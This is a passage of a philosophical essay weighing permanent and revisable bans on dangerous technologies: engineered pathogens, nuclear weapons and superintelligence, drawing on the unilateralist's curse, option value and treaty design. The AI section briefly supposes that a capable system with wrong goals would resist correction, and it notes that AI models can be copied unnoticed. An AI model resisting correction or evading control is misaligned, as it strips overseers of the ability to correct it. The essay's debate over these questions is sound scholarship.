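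National laws have the same weakness. Suppose that 45 out of 50 countries ban a kind of research and enforce the ban perfectly. If the other five each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5%. But the countries that refuse to legislate are probably the ones that think the work is safe. If each of them has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance is about 41%, despite the 45 bans. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that, without international law, deferring to national laws only moves the unilateralist's curse from individuals to nations.

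This calculation holds only if the fifty actors err independently. If they all relied on the same safety study, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that any of them went ahead could be as low as 1%. The curse also doesn't affect everyone equally. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility will act more cautiously. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate how cautious they should be in one version of their model, where a project is as likely to be good as bad. If four people can start the project, each should go ahead only if their estimate of its value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Careful laboratories might follow such a rule, but foreclosures are mainly needed to guard against careless laboratories.

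A more damaging reply is that societies already deal with the curse in many areas. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. For most other technologies, the reply succeeds, and successors can rely on their own regulators.

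The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that acting alone has mostly been good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their advice to defer to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved of leaking them. But people may remember the dissidents who were right better than the ones who were wrong. And no historical record could include a unilateral act that killed everyone, so the good record of past dissidents is weak evidence about technologies that might.

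The curse also applies to people who foreclose a technology. Bostrom and his co-authors extend it to cases where any one party can spoil a project the others want. If each of ten generations has an independent 5% chance of wrongly destroying a useful technology for good, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. The most frightened generation would then decide for all the others, much as the most optimistic laboratory does in the first example. Defenders of protective foreclosure should therefore want wide agreement before anyone destroys something that successors could not recreate.

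### Keeping the weapon

A government could also use the argument in bad faith. Suppose it builds a stock of engineered virus, forbids every later government to make any, and arranges to burn its own stock on its last day in office. It would have had a weapon for its whole term while denying one to everyone else. Its successors would have good reason to suspect that the policy was meant to secure power rather than safety.

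The government's hypocrisy would not make the virus any less dangerous. If one drunk driver takes another's car keys, the people on the road are still safer. But the first driver should give up his own keys too, for the same reason. If the virus is too dangerous for any government to hold, this one has to destroy its stock now. If it claims that it can be trusted with the virus but its successors can't, it needs evidence for its low opinion of their judgement as well as for the danger.

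Some unequal arrangements can still protect third parties. Two laboratories are allowed to keep smallpox virus for research while everyone else is forbidden to, and one of them might need it to test a drug that would help anyone in an outbreak. Such an exemption seems fair if its purpose is to protect the people at risk and the same rule decides who may hold the virus in 2026 and in 2060. But even a rule that applies equally to each generation burdens ministers near the end of their careers less than it burdens people now at school.

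### Five tests

The argument and the replies to these objections imply five tests for a protective foreclosure.

| Test | What the people who foreclose must show |
|---|---|
| Grave and irreversible harm to third parties | The technology could kill or permanently disempower large numbers of people who did not choose to use it |
| Necessity | Successors could not prevent the harm in time by their own laws or defences |
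| Proportion | The danger removed is greater than the loss to successors |
| Least restrictive means | No milder measure would protect third parties as well |
| Equal application | The people who impose the restriction give up the technology too |

The harm has to be irreversible because successors who can recover from a disaster can also learn from it, by holding an inquiry and changing the law, as people have often done after industrial accidents. Necessity and least restrictive means are easy to confuse, but a foreclosure can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it may be necessary to act against a pathogen now, but shutting laboratories is not the least restrictive means if licensing them would work as well.

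It is harder to settle how much evidence of danger is enough. Ekeli suggests that it is prima facie wrong to impose a risk that threatens future people's ability to meet their physical needs, if the risk assessment rests on scientifically based scenarios of harm. This standard rules out acting on fantasy but does not require proof. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004), Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He might say he knows it is unloaded, yet reasonably refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. He argues that policymakers may likewise act on evidence too weak for a textbook, though scientists should still judge how good that evidence is.

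This lower standard of proof must also apply to the dangers of a ban. If preliminary evidence that a virus might escape is enough to justify destroying it, preliminary evidence that its loss would cripple a vaccine programme must count as a reason to keep it. Otherwise a government could win every argument by describing a catastrophe that supports its position.

### An engineered pathogen

Of the three technologies, the argument best fits a pathogen that scientists have altered to spread more easily. One infected technician could start a pandemic, and nobody can take back a virus once it is spreading on several continents. The people at risk also cannot count on defending themselves in time. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but well over a million people had died by the time British and American regulators authorised vaccines that December.

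Virologists may still dispute whether the test of necessity is met, because faster vaccines and better ventilation could contain a future outbreak, and existing safety reviews might prevent one. Armstrong is sceptical about the reviews. He says that in the controversy over experiments that altered flu viruses, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with closely aligned priorities. He thinks these procedures suit ordinary laboratory risks but were not designed for small chances of an enormous disaster.

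Whether a ban is proportionate depends on how much it covers. Forbidding laboratories to make one deadly flu strain more contagious would deprive successors of little, while forbidding all experiments that alter viruses would stop a good deal of vaccine research. Some researchers think that even the narrow ban would leave people less prepared for a strain that evolves naturally. Damon's group made a similar argument about smallpox.

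Milder measures have worked before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. These examples weaken the case for destroying a whole field's knowledge, but they are less reassuring about a state weapons programme, which would have no reason to join a moratorium or publish its results.

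Narrow restrictions on the most dangerous strains can therefore pass all five tests, provided they also apply to military laboratories. A ban on virology would fail the test of proportion, and probably the test of least restrictive means.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons easily pass the first test. A large nuclear war would kill people in countries that took no part in it. Smoke from burning cities might also cool the climate enough to ruin harvests worldwide, although scientists dispute how severe the cooling would be.

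The curse applies less well to nuclear weapons, because only nine countries have them and launching one is rarely a well-meant mistake about the common good. It applies better to the spread of knowledge. Bostrom and his co-authors report that only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. The staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Now that the mechanism is public, governments that want to deny successors the bomb have to concentrate on enriched uranium, plutonium and the factories that make them.

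The main disagreement is over necessity and proportion. Supporters of *deterrence*, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, think that nuclear weapons have kept the great powers from fighting one another. If so, abolition could make a large conventional war more likely, and the losing side might race to rebuild the bomb. Opponents answer that a single failure of deterrence is enough to cause a catastrophe. Both sides claim to be protecting third parties, so premise 1 does not settle the dispute. They disagree about how likely each kind of war is, and the historical evidence is thin because the world has had only one nuclear age.

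Governments have milder means than letting nuclear engineering die out, since inspectors can watch enrichment plants while reactors go on supplying power.

Current arrangements do worst on equal application. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but more than half a century later they are still armed. A newer treaty, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons for all its members, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. Defenders of the older treaty can say that nine nuclear powers may well be less dangerous than forty. That justifies limiting the number for now, but not letting the five keep their weapons indefinitely.

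### Uncontrolled AI

People disagree about whether AI passes the first test. Uncontrolled AI passes it by definition, but it is much harder to establish whether a given system would be uncontrolled. Researchers who expect a disaster point out that a very capable system with the wrong goals would have reasons to resist correction. Others think that developers will find and fix such faults before a system is powerful enough for them to matter. Shue can appeal to the physics of ice sheets, but researchers do not yet have a comparable science for predicting how a superintelligence would behave. Someone who applies Ekeli's second condition strictly might reject the case for a ban, while someone who follows Hansson might accept it because full proof could come only once the catastrophe happens.

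Armstrong expects the curse to be especially strong under these conditions. When there is little data about a rare disaster, people have to rely on theoretical models, which produce very different estimates. The developer with the most reassuring model is then the most likely to go ahead.

A ban may be necessary because nobody could count on correcting the system after a mistake. But successors might still be able to stop it from being built, and a government in 2035 might understand the danger better than one in 2026. Defenders of acting now therefore have to show that a later ban would come too late or, in Shue's terms, that this may be the last opportunity. Perhaps many more groups will be able to build such a system, or a copied model would be impossible to recall. Nobody knows when a ban would become too late, which is a reason to act early but also makes the claim impossible to check.

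A ban that prevented only uncontrolled AI would deprive successors of almost nothing, since hardly anyone wants a machine that nobody can correct. A ban on all superintelligence could deny them enormous benefits if a controlled version would cure diseases or end poverty. As with Mill's example of poison, a rule that stops the dangerous kind will also stop the useful kind until someone can reliably tell the two apart before building them. The wider ban is therefore easiest to defend while nobody can make that distinction.

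Whether a ban is justified depends as much on its means as on its aim. A government could license the largest AI training runs (the computations that produce new models) or inspect the data centres that carry them out. These measures would take much less from successors than destroying the world's advanced chips, which people also use for medicine and weather forecasting. Licensing might be enough while only a few organisations could build a dangerous system. If anyone with a home computer could build one, enforcement would become far more intrusive. Barrett and Schmidt discuss a similar case from Nick Bostrom, who asks whether a world in which people could build nuclear weapons in their garages might need a global surveillance state. A ban that needed such a state would be hard to call proportionate, because the state would endanger the freedom of third parties.

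A ban that applies equally to everyone cannot exempt a government's own military programmes, though governments would find that exemption the most tempting. A government that banned private companies from building superintelligence while its own defence ministry kept building it would leave everyone exposed to the same accident. It would also leave its successors a finished system rather than one that nobody had yet built.

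## The view that some technologies should be given up for good

A generation that wants to protect third parties could ban a technology for ten years and then review the evidence. Some people think that certain technologies are too dangerous for a temporary ban and that humanity should give them up for good. They need not believe that future generations will be reckless, because most of their arguments apply just as much to a careful government in 2200.

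### A gamble nobody may take

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave this view its best-known foundation in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. As Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* explains, Jonas thought that people's power to change the world was growing while their ability to predict the results was shrinking. He therefore proposed a new basic duty to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". An essay on the book, transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), takes "genuine" to cover autonomy and dignity as well as survival. A comfortable life under an AI that people could never overrule would not meet this standard.

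Jonas concluded that nobody may gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole". When a hopeful forecast and one that ends in the loss of humanity both seem credible, he argued, people should act on the fearful one, because they can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He also thought that technological projects gather momentum, so that people who freely take the first step may be unable to stop later. He accepted that everyone gambles with other people's interests to some extent. He even let a statesman risk a nation's existence to save it from destruction, but he held that no purpose could justify risking humanity.

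Jonas would have forbidden the first atomic test without weighing its expected harms against its benefits. In an essay for Wired (2000), Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, recounts that the physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, and ending the war a few days sooner might have saved more lives than that. Including everyone who would never have been born changes the comparison.

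But the physicist Edward Teller said he was later able to dismiss the danger entirely. The danger was then no longer a reason to forbid a test under Jonas's rule. The rule therefore supports a permanent ban only if nobody can ever dismiss the danger.

### When refusing is also a gamble

Jonas's rule cannot guide a choice in which every option endangers humanity. Suppose a risky line of virus research is the only way to develop a vaccine against a natural disease that could kill everyone. Humanity is at risk whether or not the research is done. The rule forbids both options, so people have to compare the two risks after all. Some people think superintelligence presents the same dilemma, because humanity may need it to survive other dangers.

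A defender of Jonas can answer that the two risks are rarely equal. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 3,000 centuries. If those hazards had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a trillion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because humans could only observe a history in which they survived. Still, it suggests that humanity can tolerate natural dangers while it decides whether to build a new technology.

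The reply is much less convincing for dangers that people create. If more laboratories are learning to engineer pathogens, and an AI system could help stop an outbreak, then refusing the AI carries a risk that humanity has no long record of surviving. Jonas's rule was supposed to make estimates of danger unnecessary, but it cannot settle such a case without an estimate of both dangers.

### Knowledge that nobody can take back

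Joy wrote his essay because he feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a microscopic machine could keep multiplying after an accident. He also thought that knowledge alone, which anyone can copy, might be enough to cause mass destruction without a material like uranium that has to be mined and refined.

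He considered two ways to escape the dangers and rejected both. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Defensive machines that hunted down dangerous ones could malfunction and attack the living world. He saw only one realistic alternative, *relinquishment*, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

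His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. The reasoning was that creating them would take an enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if it never created them. A weapon that others could copy in 2000 would still be useful to them in 2050, so the argument supports giving up such weapons permanently better than it supports delaying them.

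Joy's three fields fit the model less well, as he recognised. Governments had developed biological weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and civil work was hard to separate from military work. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and expected people to resist the loss of privacy. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the transhumanist Max More dismissed global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic.

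It is also hard to know which technologies to give up. In 2000, Joy thought molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything, were quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. By the end of 2020, researchers had used genetic engineering to make vaccines against COVID-19. Joy never proposed giving up all genetic engineering, and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. But governments acting on his fears in 2000 would have had to guess which research could lead to a plague without also stopping the research that led to the vaccines.

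### Campaigns against superintelligence

Stop AI, an American group that practises non-violent civil disobedience, proposed in about early 2025 that governments permanently ban smarter-than-human AI. It argued that no experiment can prove that such a system will stay safe forever, which is the premise that Jonas's rule needs.

The premise is true, but it is also true of vaccines and bridges. Stop AI could answer that a bridge cannot kill everyone, which is Jonas's point. But this reasoning can lead to sweeping demands. Stop AI wanted governments to destroy every model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and to phase out neural networks trained with more than 10^12 operations, a ten-trillionth of the number it believed GPT-4 had used. The group conceded that doing this too quickly could cause infrastructure to collapse, but said this would be better than extinction.

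US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a much narrower permanent ban. Their bill, announced on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban superintelligence for good but pause other advanced AI only until a regulator had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill later that month, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, but it has not left committee. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders intends to revive it in January.

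Not all supporters of the bill give reasons for a permanent ban. In Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argues much as Jonas did that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is less than a permanent ban. Other campaigners openly ask for a ban that could be lifted. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 would end the prohibition once scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable.

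A permanent ban also leaves its definition to people who will know far more about AI than its drafters. In an early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covered systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When the sponsors introduced the bill, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. If the drafters revised the definition that quickly, later legislators will probably want to revise it too.

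### Twenty reviews

Another argument for permanence requires only that the danger last a long time. Each time a government reviews a ban, it might wrongly lift it. Suppose there are 20 independent reviews, each with a 5% chance of this mistake, and the technology stays too dangerous throughout. The chance that the ban survives all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that it is wrongly lifted is about 64%. With a review every five years, that would be the risk over a century. To keep the total risk down to 5%, the chance of error at each review would have to be about 0.26%.

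Reviewing the ban less often would reduce the risk. Under Jefferson's rule, governments would reconsider it only every 19 years, so a century would contain five reviews and the total would be about 23%. A wrongful lifting might also do no harm, because successors could restore the ban before anyone built anything. But restoring it would be too late if a laboratory had already published the recipe for a pathogen.

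The sum assumes that reviewers learn nothing. If the chance of error starts at 5% and halves at each review, the total chance of error stays below 10% however many reviews there are. If it falls by only a fifth each time, the total levels off at about 22%. Teller's second look at the atmosphere is an example of such learning. But reviewers learn about a danger mainly through research, so a ban strict enough to stop the research would also stop most of the learning. The ban itself could then be part of the reason that the chance of error never falls, as supporters of a permanent ban say it won't.

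Even a ban that is called permanent remains open to review. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing the prohibition in the Sanders bill would take another act of Congress. Americans elect a new House every two years, so twenty Congresses could reverse it within 40 years. Most would probably not take up the question, which gives some protection. A generation could rule out a wrongful reversal only by destroying the materials and knowledge needed for the technology, but later generations could then never correct a mistaken ban.

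### Closing the gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for limits on AI that are mostly not permanent, although they sound permanent. In 2023 he urged governments to "close the gates" to superhuman general-purpose AI by capping the computation that anyone may use to train or run a neural network. His revised proposal of 2025 would bar AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general, and especially superintelligence, while developers concentrated on powerful tools that people can trust.

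His 2023 argument was mainly for waiting. He reasoned that humanity can always build superhuman AI later, when it can do so safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas a disastrous launch cannot be undone. He also expected weaker systems to deliver many of the same benefits, though more slowly. These points support refusing to build superhuman AI for as long as it is dangerous, but they give no reason to refuse a system that people have learned to control.

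Two of his other arguments concern problems that better safety engineering would not remove. The first is that a machine will obey harmful orders unless it can refuse them, and if it can refuse them, it is not fully under human control. The second is that even a perfectly obedient system would so alarm rival governments that they might attack to seize or destroy it. But people might accept a machine that refused to help with murder if they could still switch it off, and a trusted international institution might reassure the rival governments. The arguments therefore justify refusing to build such machines for a long time more easily than refusing forever.

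Advocates of giving up a technology also need to show that humanity can sustain the refusal. Many countries forbid cloning human babies, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Restraint over editing the genes of embryos has already failed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins with edited genes, although most scientists thought it far too early to try. His experiment endangered the children, but one such defector would be enough to endanger the world if the technology were a pandemic pathogen. These refusals are also only decades old, so they are weak evidence that people can give up a technology for centuries.

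### Technologies with no use worth keeping

If a technology has no good use, future generations lose very little from a permanent ban, even if the danger eventually passes. Biological weapons come close to having no good use, because they can spread beyond their targets and armies have other ways to fight. A permanent ban on making them can also leave doctors free to study natural diseases. The ban still has a drawback, because inspectors have to tell a weapons programme from a vaccine laboratory, and Joy thought verification becomes harder as the forbidden work comes to resemble the permitted work.

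Mirror bacteria may be another example. These are hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise them, and recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. Mirror-image molecules might make useful drugs, but chemists can produce those without making a living organism.

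The case for giving up nuclear explosives is harder to make, because people who believe in deterrence think the weapons themselves are worth keeping. Genetics and nanotechnology have so many good uses that only particular projects within them could be candidates for being given up permanently.

A permanent ban is even harder to justify for superintelligence. Sanders describes what he wants to ban as a mind "beyond our control", but his bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so it would also forbid a system that people could reliably correct. He accepts that AI has value in scientific research and health care. To justify forbidding controllable systems forever, his supporters would have to show that reliable control is impossible, or that no government or company could ever be trusted with superintelligence. Nobody has shown either, so the evidence supports a ban now much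 more strongly than a permanent one.

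## The view that a ban must stay open to revision

Some people who would ban superintelligence today want later generations to be able to lift the ban once they know more. They think the present generation knows too little either to permit a dangerous technology or to forbid it forever. *Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a moratorium on advanced AI could be very valuable if it lasted years or decades, but that a permanent one would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would miss most of what it could have achieved.

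### The value of not committing yet

Economists studying wilderness worked out the general argument in the 1970s. A government that leaves a canyon alone can still dam it next year, but once it builds the dam it cannot get the canyon back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this difference gives the government an extra reason to wait if it expects to learn more about what the canyon is worth. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the gain from waiting *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

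Waiting brings this gain only if people are uncertain about the outcome, cannot undo the step and can expect to learn something in the meantime. They do not have to be averse to risk. Even a government that was willing to gamble and cared only about the average result would do better to wait if it would lose little and learn a lot by doing so.

The same reasoning counts against an irreversible ban. A generation that destroys the last samples and lets the experts retire binds its successors about as firmly as one that builds the dam.

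### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 70% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to humanity if people build it now and 90 if they build it after a delay. If it is unsafe, building it costs 1,000. The expected value of building now is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230.

A permanent ban yields 0. Under a revisable ban, researchers study the technology while nobody builds it, and then successors decide. Suppose that they always lift the ban if the technology is safe, and let *e* be the chance that they wrongly lift it if the technology is unsafe. The expected value is then

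0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 1,000 × *e* = 63 − 300*e*.

The revisable ban therefore beats the permanent one as long as *e* is below 0.21. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, *e* has to be below 0.021. Someone who puts the loss of humanity at a million on this scale would need *e* to be below about 0.0002, and will probably conclude that no review is that reliable and, like Jonas, favor a permanent ban. Because every further review is another chance to make the mistake, *e* has to be the probability of making it in any of the reviews, not just one.

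Successors might also keep a ban on a technology that is safe. If *d* is the chance of that error, the expected value falls to 63 × (1 − *d*) − 300*e*. For this to be positive, successors must be nearly five times as likely to lift the ban when the technology is safe as when it is unsafe. With a loss of 10,000, they must be about 48 times as likely. If they decided by tossing a coin, the revisable ban would be worth about −119, much worse than never reconsidering. The value of a right to revise therefore depends on how well successors could tell a safe technology from a dangerous one, which is itself a hard question.

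An optimist may still have reason to wait. Suppose the chance that the technology is safe is 95%. Building now is then worth 45 on average, so a government that looked only at that figure would go ahead. A revisable ban with *e* at 0.1 and no needless delay beyond the first would be worth 80.5. In this example the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, but avoiding most of the remaining danger is worth far more.

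### Whether waiting teaches anything

The calculation assumes that somebody learns something during the ban. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's model similarly assumes that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. That is reasonable for a canyon, because biologists can study its wildlife while it is there, but less reasonable for a machine, because engineers often learn how a machine behaves by building it. A ban that stopped the research would also stop most of this learning, and the quasi-option value would then be close to zero.

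The obvious remedy is to let some work continue. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need modifying when people can develop a little at a time instead of all at once or not at all. Virologists can study harmless relatives of a dangerous strain, and AI researchers can experiment on weaker models. Such work is worth doing if it teaches people a lot without bringing the dangerous version closer. Much of the disagreement over how to delay superintelligence is about whether AI experiments meet these conditions.

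### How treaties let successors change their minds

Governments have already written bans that later governments can reconsider. The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, adopted in Madrid in 1991, prohibits all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date. Until 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs can amend it only unanimously. After that, any of them can demand a conference to review it.

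After 2048, a change will need the support of a majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991, and it cannot take effect until all 26 have ratified it. The mining ban must also stay in place until binding rules are in force for deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. If the conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect three years later, any party may give notice and leave after another two years. A country could not lawfully start mining by this route until about 2053.

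The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term of 25 years because West Germany and Italy, among others, were reluctant in the 1960s to renounce the bomb forever. A majority of the members would then choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. The treaty took effect in 1970, and in May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. Countries without nuclear weapons won promises of stricter reviews and further steps towards disarmament, but they gave up the leverage that renewable periods would have given them, since the five recognised nuclear powers would have needed their support for each renewal. Members still hold a review every five years, but they no longer decide whether the treaty continues.

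Jefferson would have liked the treaty to run for renewable periods. But this would also have recreated the hazard that worried Madison, since a government that expected the treaty to lapse would have had reason to prepare a bomb beforehand.

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons have no fixed term. A member may leave either one if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice under the biological convention and 90 days' under the chemical one. It must also give its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but they don't have to accept them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly the same clause, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003, less than four years before its first nuclear test.

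A government that uses such a clause claims that the ban has become dangerous to its own country, but the weapon may be as dangerous to everyone else as ever. Each member also decides alone whether to leave, so the unilateralist's curse applies, and any member of a 190-member treaty might leave wrongly. For a technology that would let one country endanger everyone, the Antarctic protocol is the better model, because it makes lifting the ban a joint decision and requires other rules to be ready first. Its weakness is that any of 26 governments can block lifting the ban, and the drafters evidently doubted that the rest would accept this forever.

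### Waste that successors can dig up

Keeping a decision open often means keeping something dangerous where careless or malicious people may reach it, as well as careful ones. Engineers and ethicists have argued about this problem for decades in the case of nuclear waste. Spent reactor fuel stays hazardous for many thousands of years. Most countries with a plan for it intend to bury it hundreds of metres underground, but they disagree about how easy it should be to retrieve.

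*Retrievability* means designing a repository so that successors can remove its contents. Its supporters want it because a container may leak, someone may invent a better treatment, or successors may want the remaining uranium and plutonium as fuel. In the 1960s and 1970s, German operators put about 126,000 drums of lower-level radioactive waste into the Asse salt mine and did not expect to take them out. Water has been seeping into the mine since, and the authorities now plan to remove the drums, which will take decades. French law requires a deep repository to stay reversible for at least a hundred years, and German law requires that successors be able to recover highly radioactive waste for 500 years after a repository closes.

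Opponents of an open repository point to the plutonium in spent fuel. A tonne of fuel contains roughly 10 kilograms of it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. For the first few decades, a thief would need heavy shielding to survive the fuel's radiation. Much of that radiation fades within a century or two, but plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. An open repository would therefore become easier to rob as it aged, and it would need guards for longer than most states have lasted.

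Even after the shafts are sealed, a later government could reach the plutonium by digging new ones. But the digging would take years and be hard to hide, and the IAEA's policy is to keep monitoring spent fuel after burial. Sealing is therefore a better compromise than it first appears, because a government acting openly could still recover the fuel, while a thief could hardly do so in secret. In the 1980s, Sweden's advisory council on nuclear waste recommended much the same principle, that a repository should make later control unnecessary but not impossible.

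The compromise works because digging is slow and easy to notice. Building a large data centre is also fairly slow and easy to notice, but a trained AI model can be copied quickly and without attracting attention. Anyone designing a revisable ban on AI therefore has to decide which parts of the technology later generations can safely inherit.

### Proposals to suspend work on superintelligence

Most of the recent proposals for banning or delaying superintelligence would let people build it eventually. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. It would keep the ban in place until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

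A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the researchers' estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be kept in a monitored building.

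*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group, a research nonprofit whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this course Plan A and recommends it rather than predicting it. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it raises.

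The philosopher MacAskill (2026) proposes in *Idea* that the United States stop frontier development for a month once AI passes an agreed threshold, and use the month to call an international convention. Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued for a moratorium in an interview recorded in July 2026, which Wiblin summarises.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What happens by default |
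|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, in Hardin | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | The ban continues |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | Suggested conditions, including years of success in making AI safe | The ban continues |
| Plan A, by the AI Futures Project | Mainly the American and Chinese governments | Safety research that outsiders can inspect | Training resumes slowly after negotiations |
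| Convention, by MacAskill | A panel of experts confirms the threshold, then states negotiate | Technical benchmarks | The American pause lasts one month |
| Ord's moratorium, in Wiblin | Society | A compelling case for ending it | The ban continues |

### When nobody decides

Ord distinguishes a *pause*, after which development resumes automatically, from a *moratorium*, which lasts until society decides that the case for ending it is compelling. He prefers a moratorium because he thinks humanity has established neither that superintelligence would be safe nor that anyone could legitimately create it. When a pause ends, people who still think the technology is dangerous have to win a new ban, perhaps against companies that have spent the whole pause preparing. Under a moratorium, the people who want to build the technology have to win the argument. Ord wants opponents of change to have this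 advantage, which was part of the reason Jefferson disliked inherited laws.

In the example above, a moratorium makes a needless ban more likely and a wrongful lifting less likely. That trade is worthwhile on those figures, because each extra percentage point of *e*, the chance of a wrongful lifting, adds a loss of 3, compared with only 0.63 for each extra point of *d*, the chance of a needless ban.

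Ord admits that a moratorium could backfire by provoking a backlash, letting companies stockpile computing power, or leaving many developers just below the legal limit, ready to race as soon as it lifted. He also thinks that a long moratorium might become easier to keep, as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on superintelligence. He has not decided what the limit should be. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists a ceiling on capability, a speed limit on yearly gains and a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research done by AI. A speed limit would fit badly with his definition, since a technology that may advance by a fixed amount every year will reach any given level without anyone deciding that it should.

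The British peer Philip Hunt has also called for a moratorium, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cites the Statement's two conditions and wants Britain to lead the effort. Neither he nor Ord could rely on the default alone, because a moratorium determines what is lawful, but a government afraid of its rivals may not wait for the law to change.

### How much evidence would be enough

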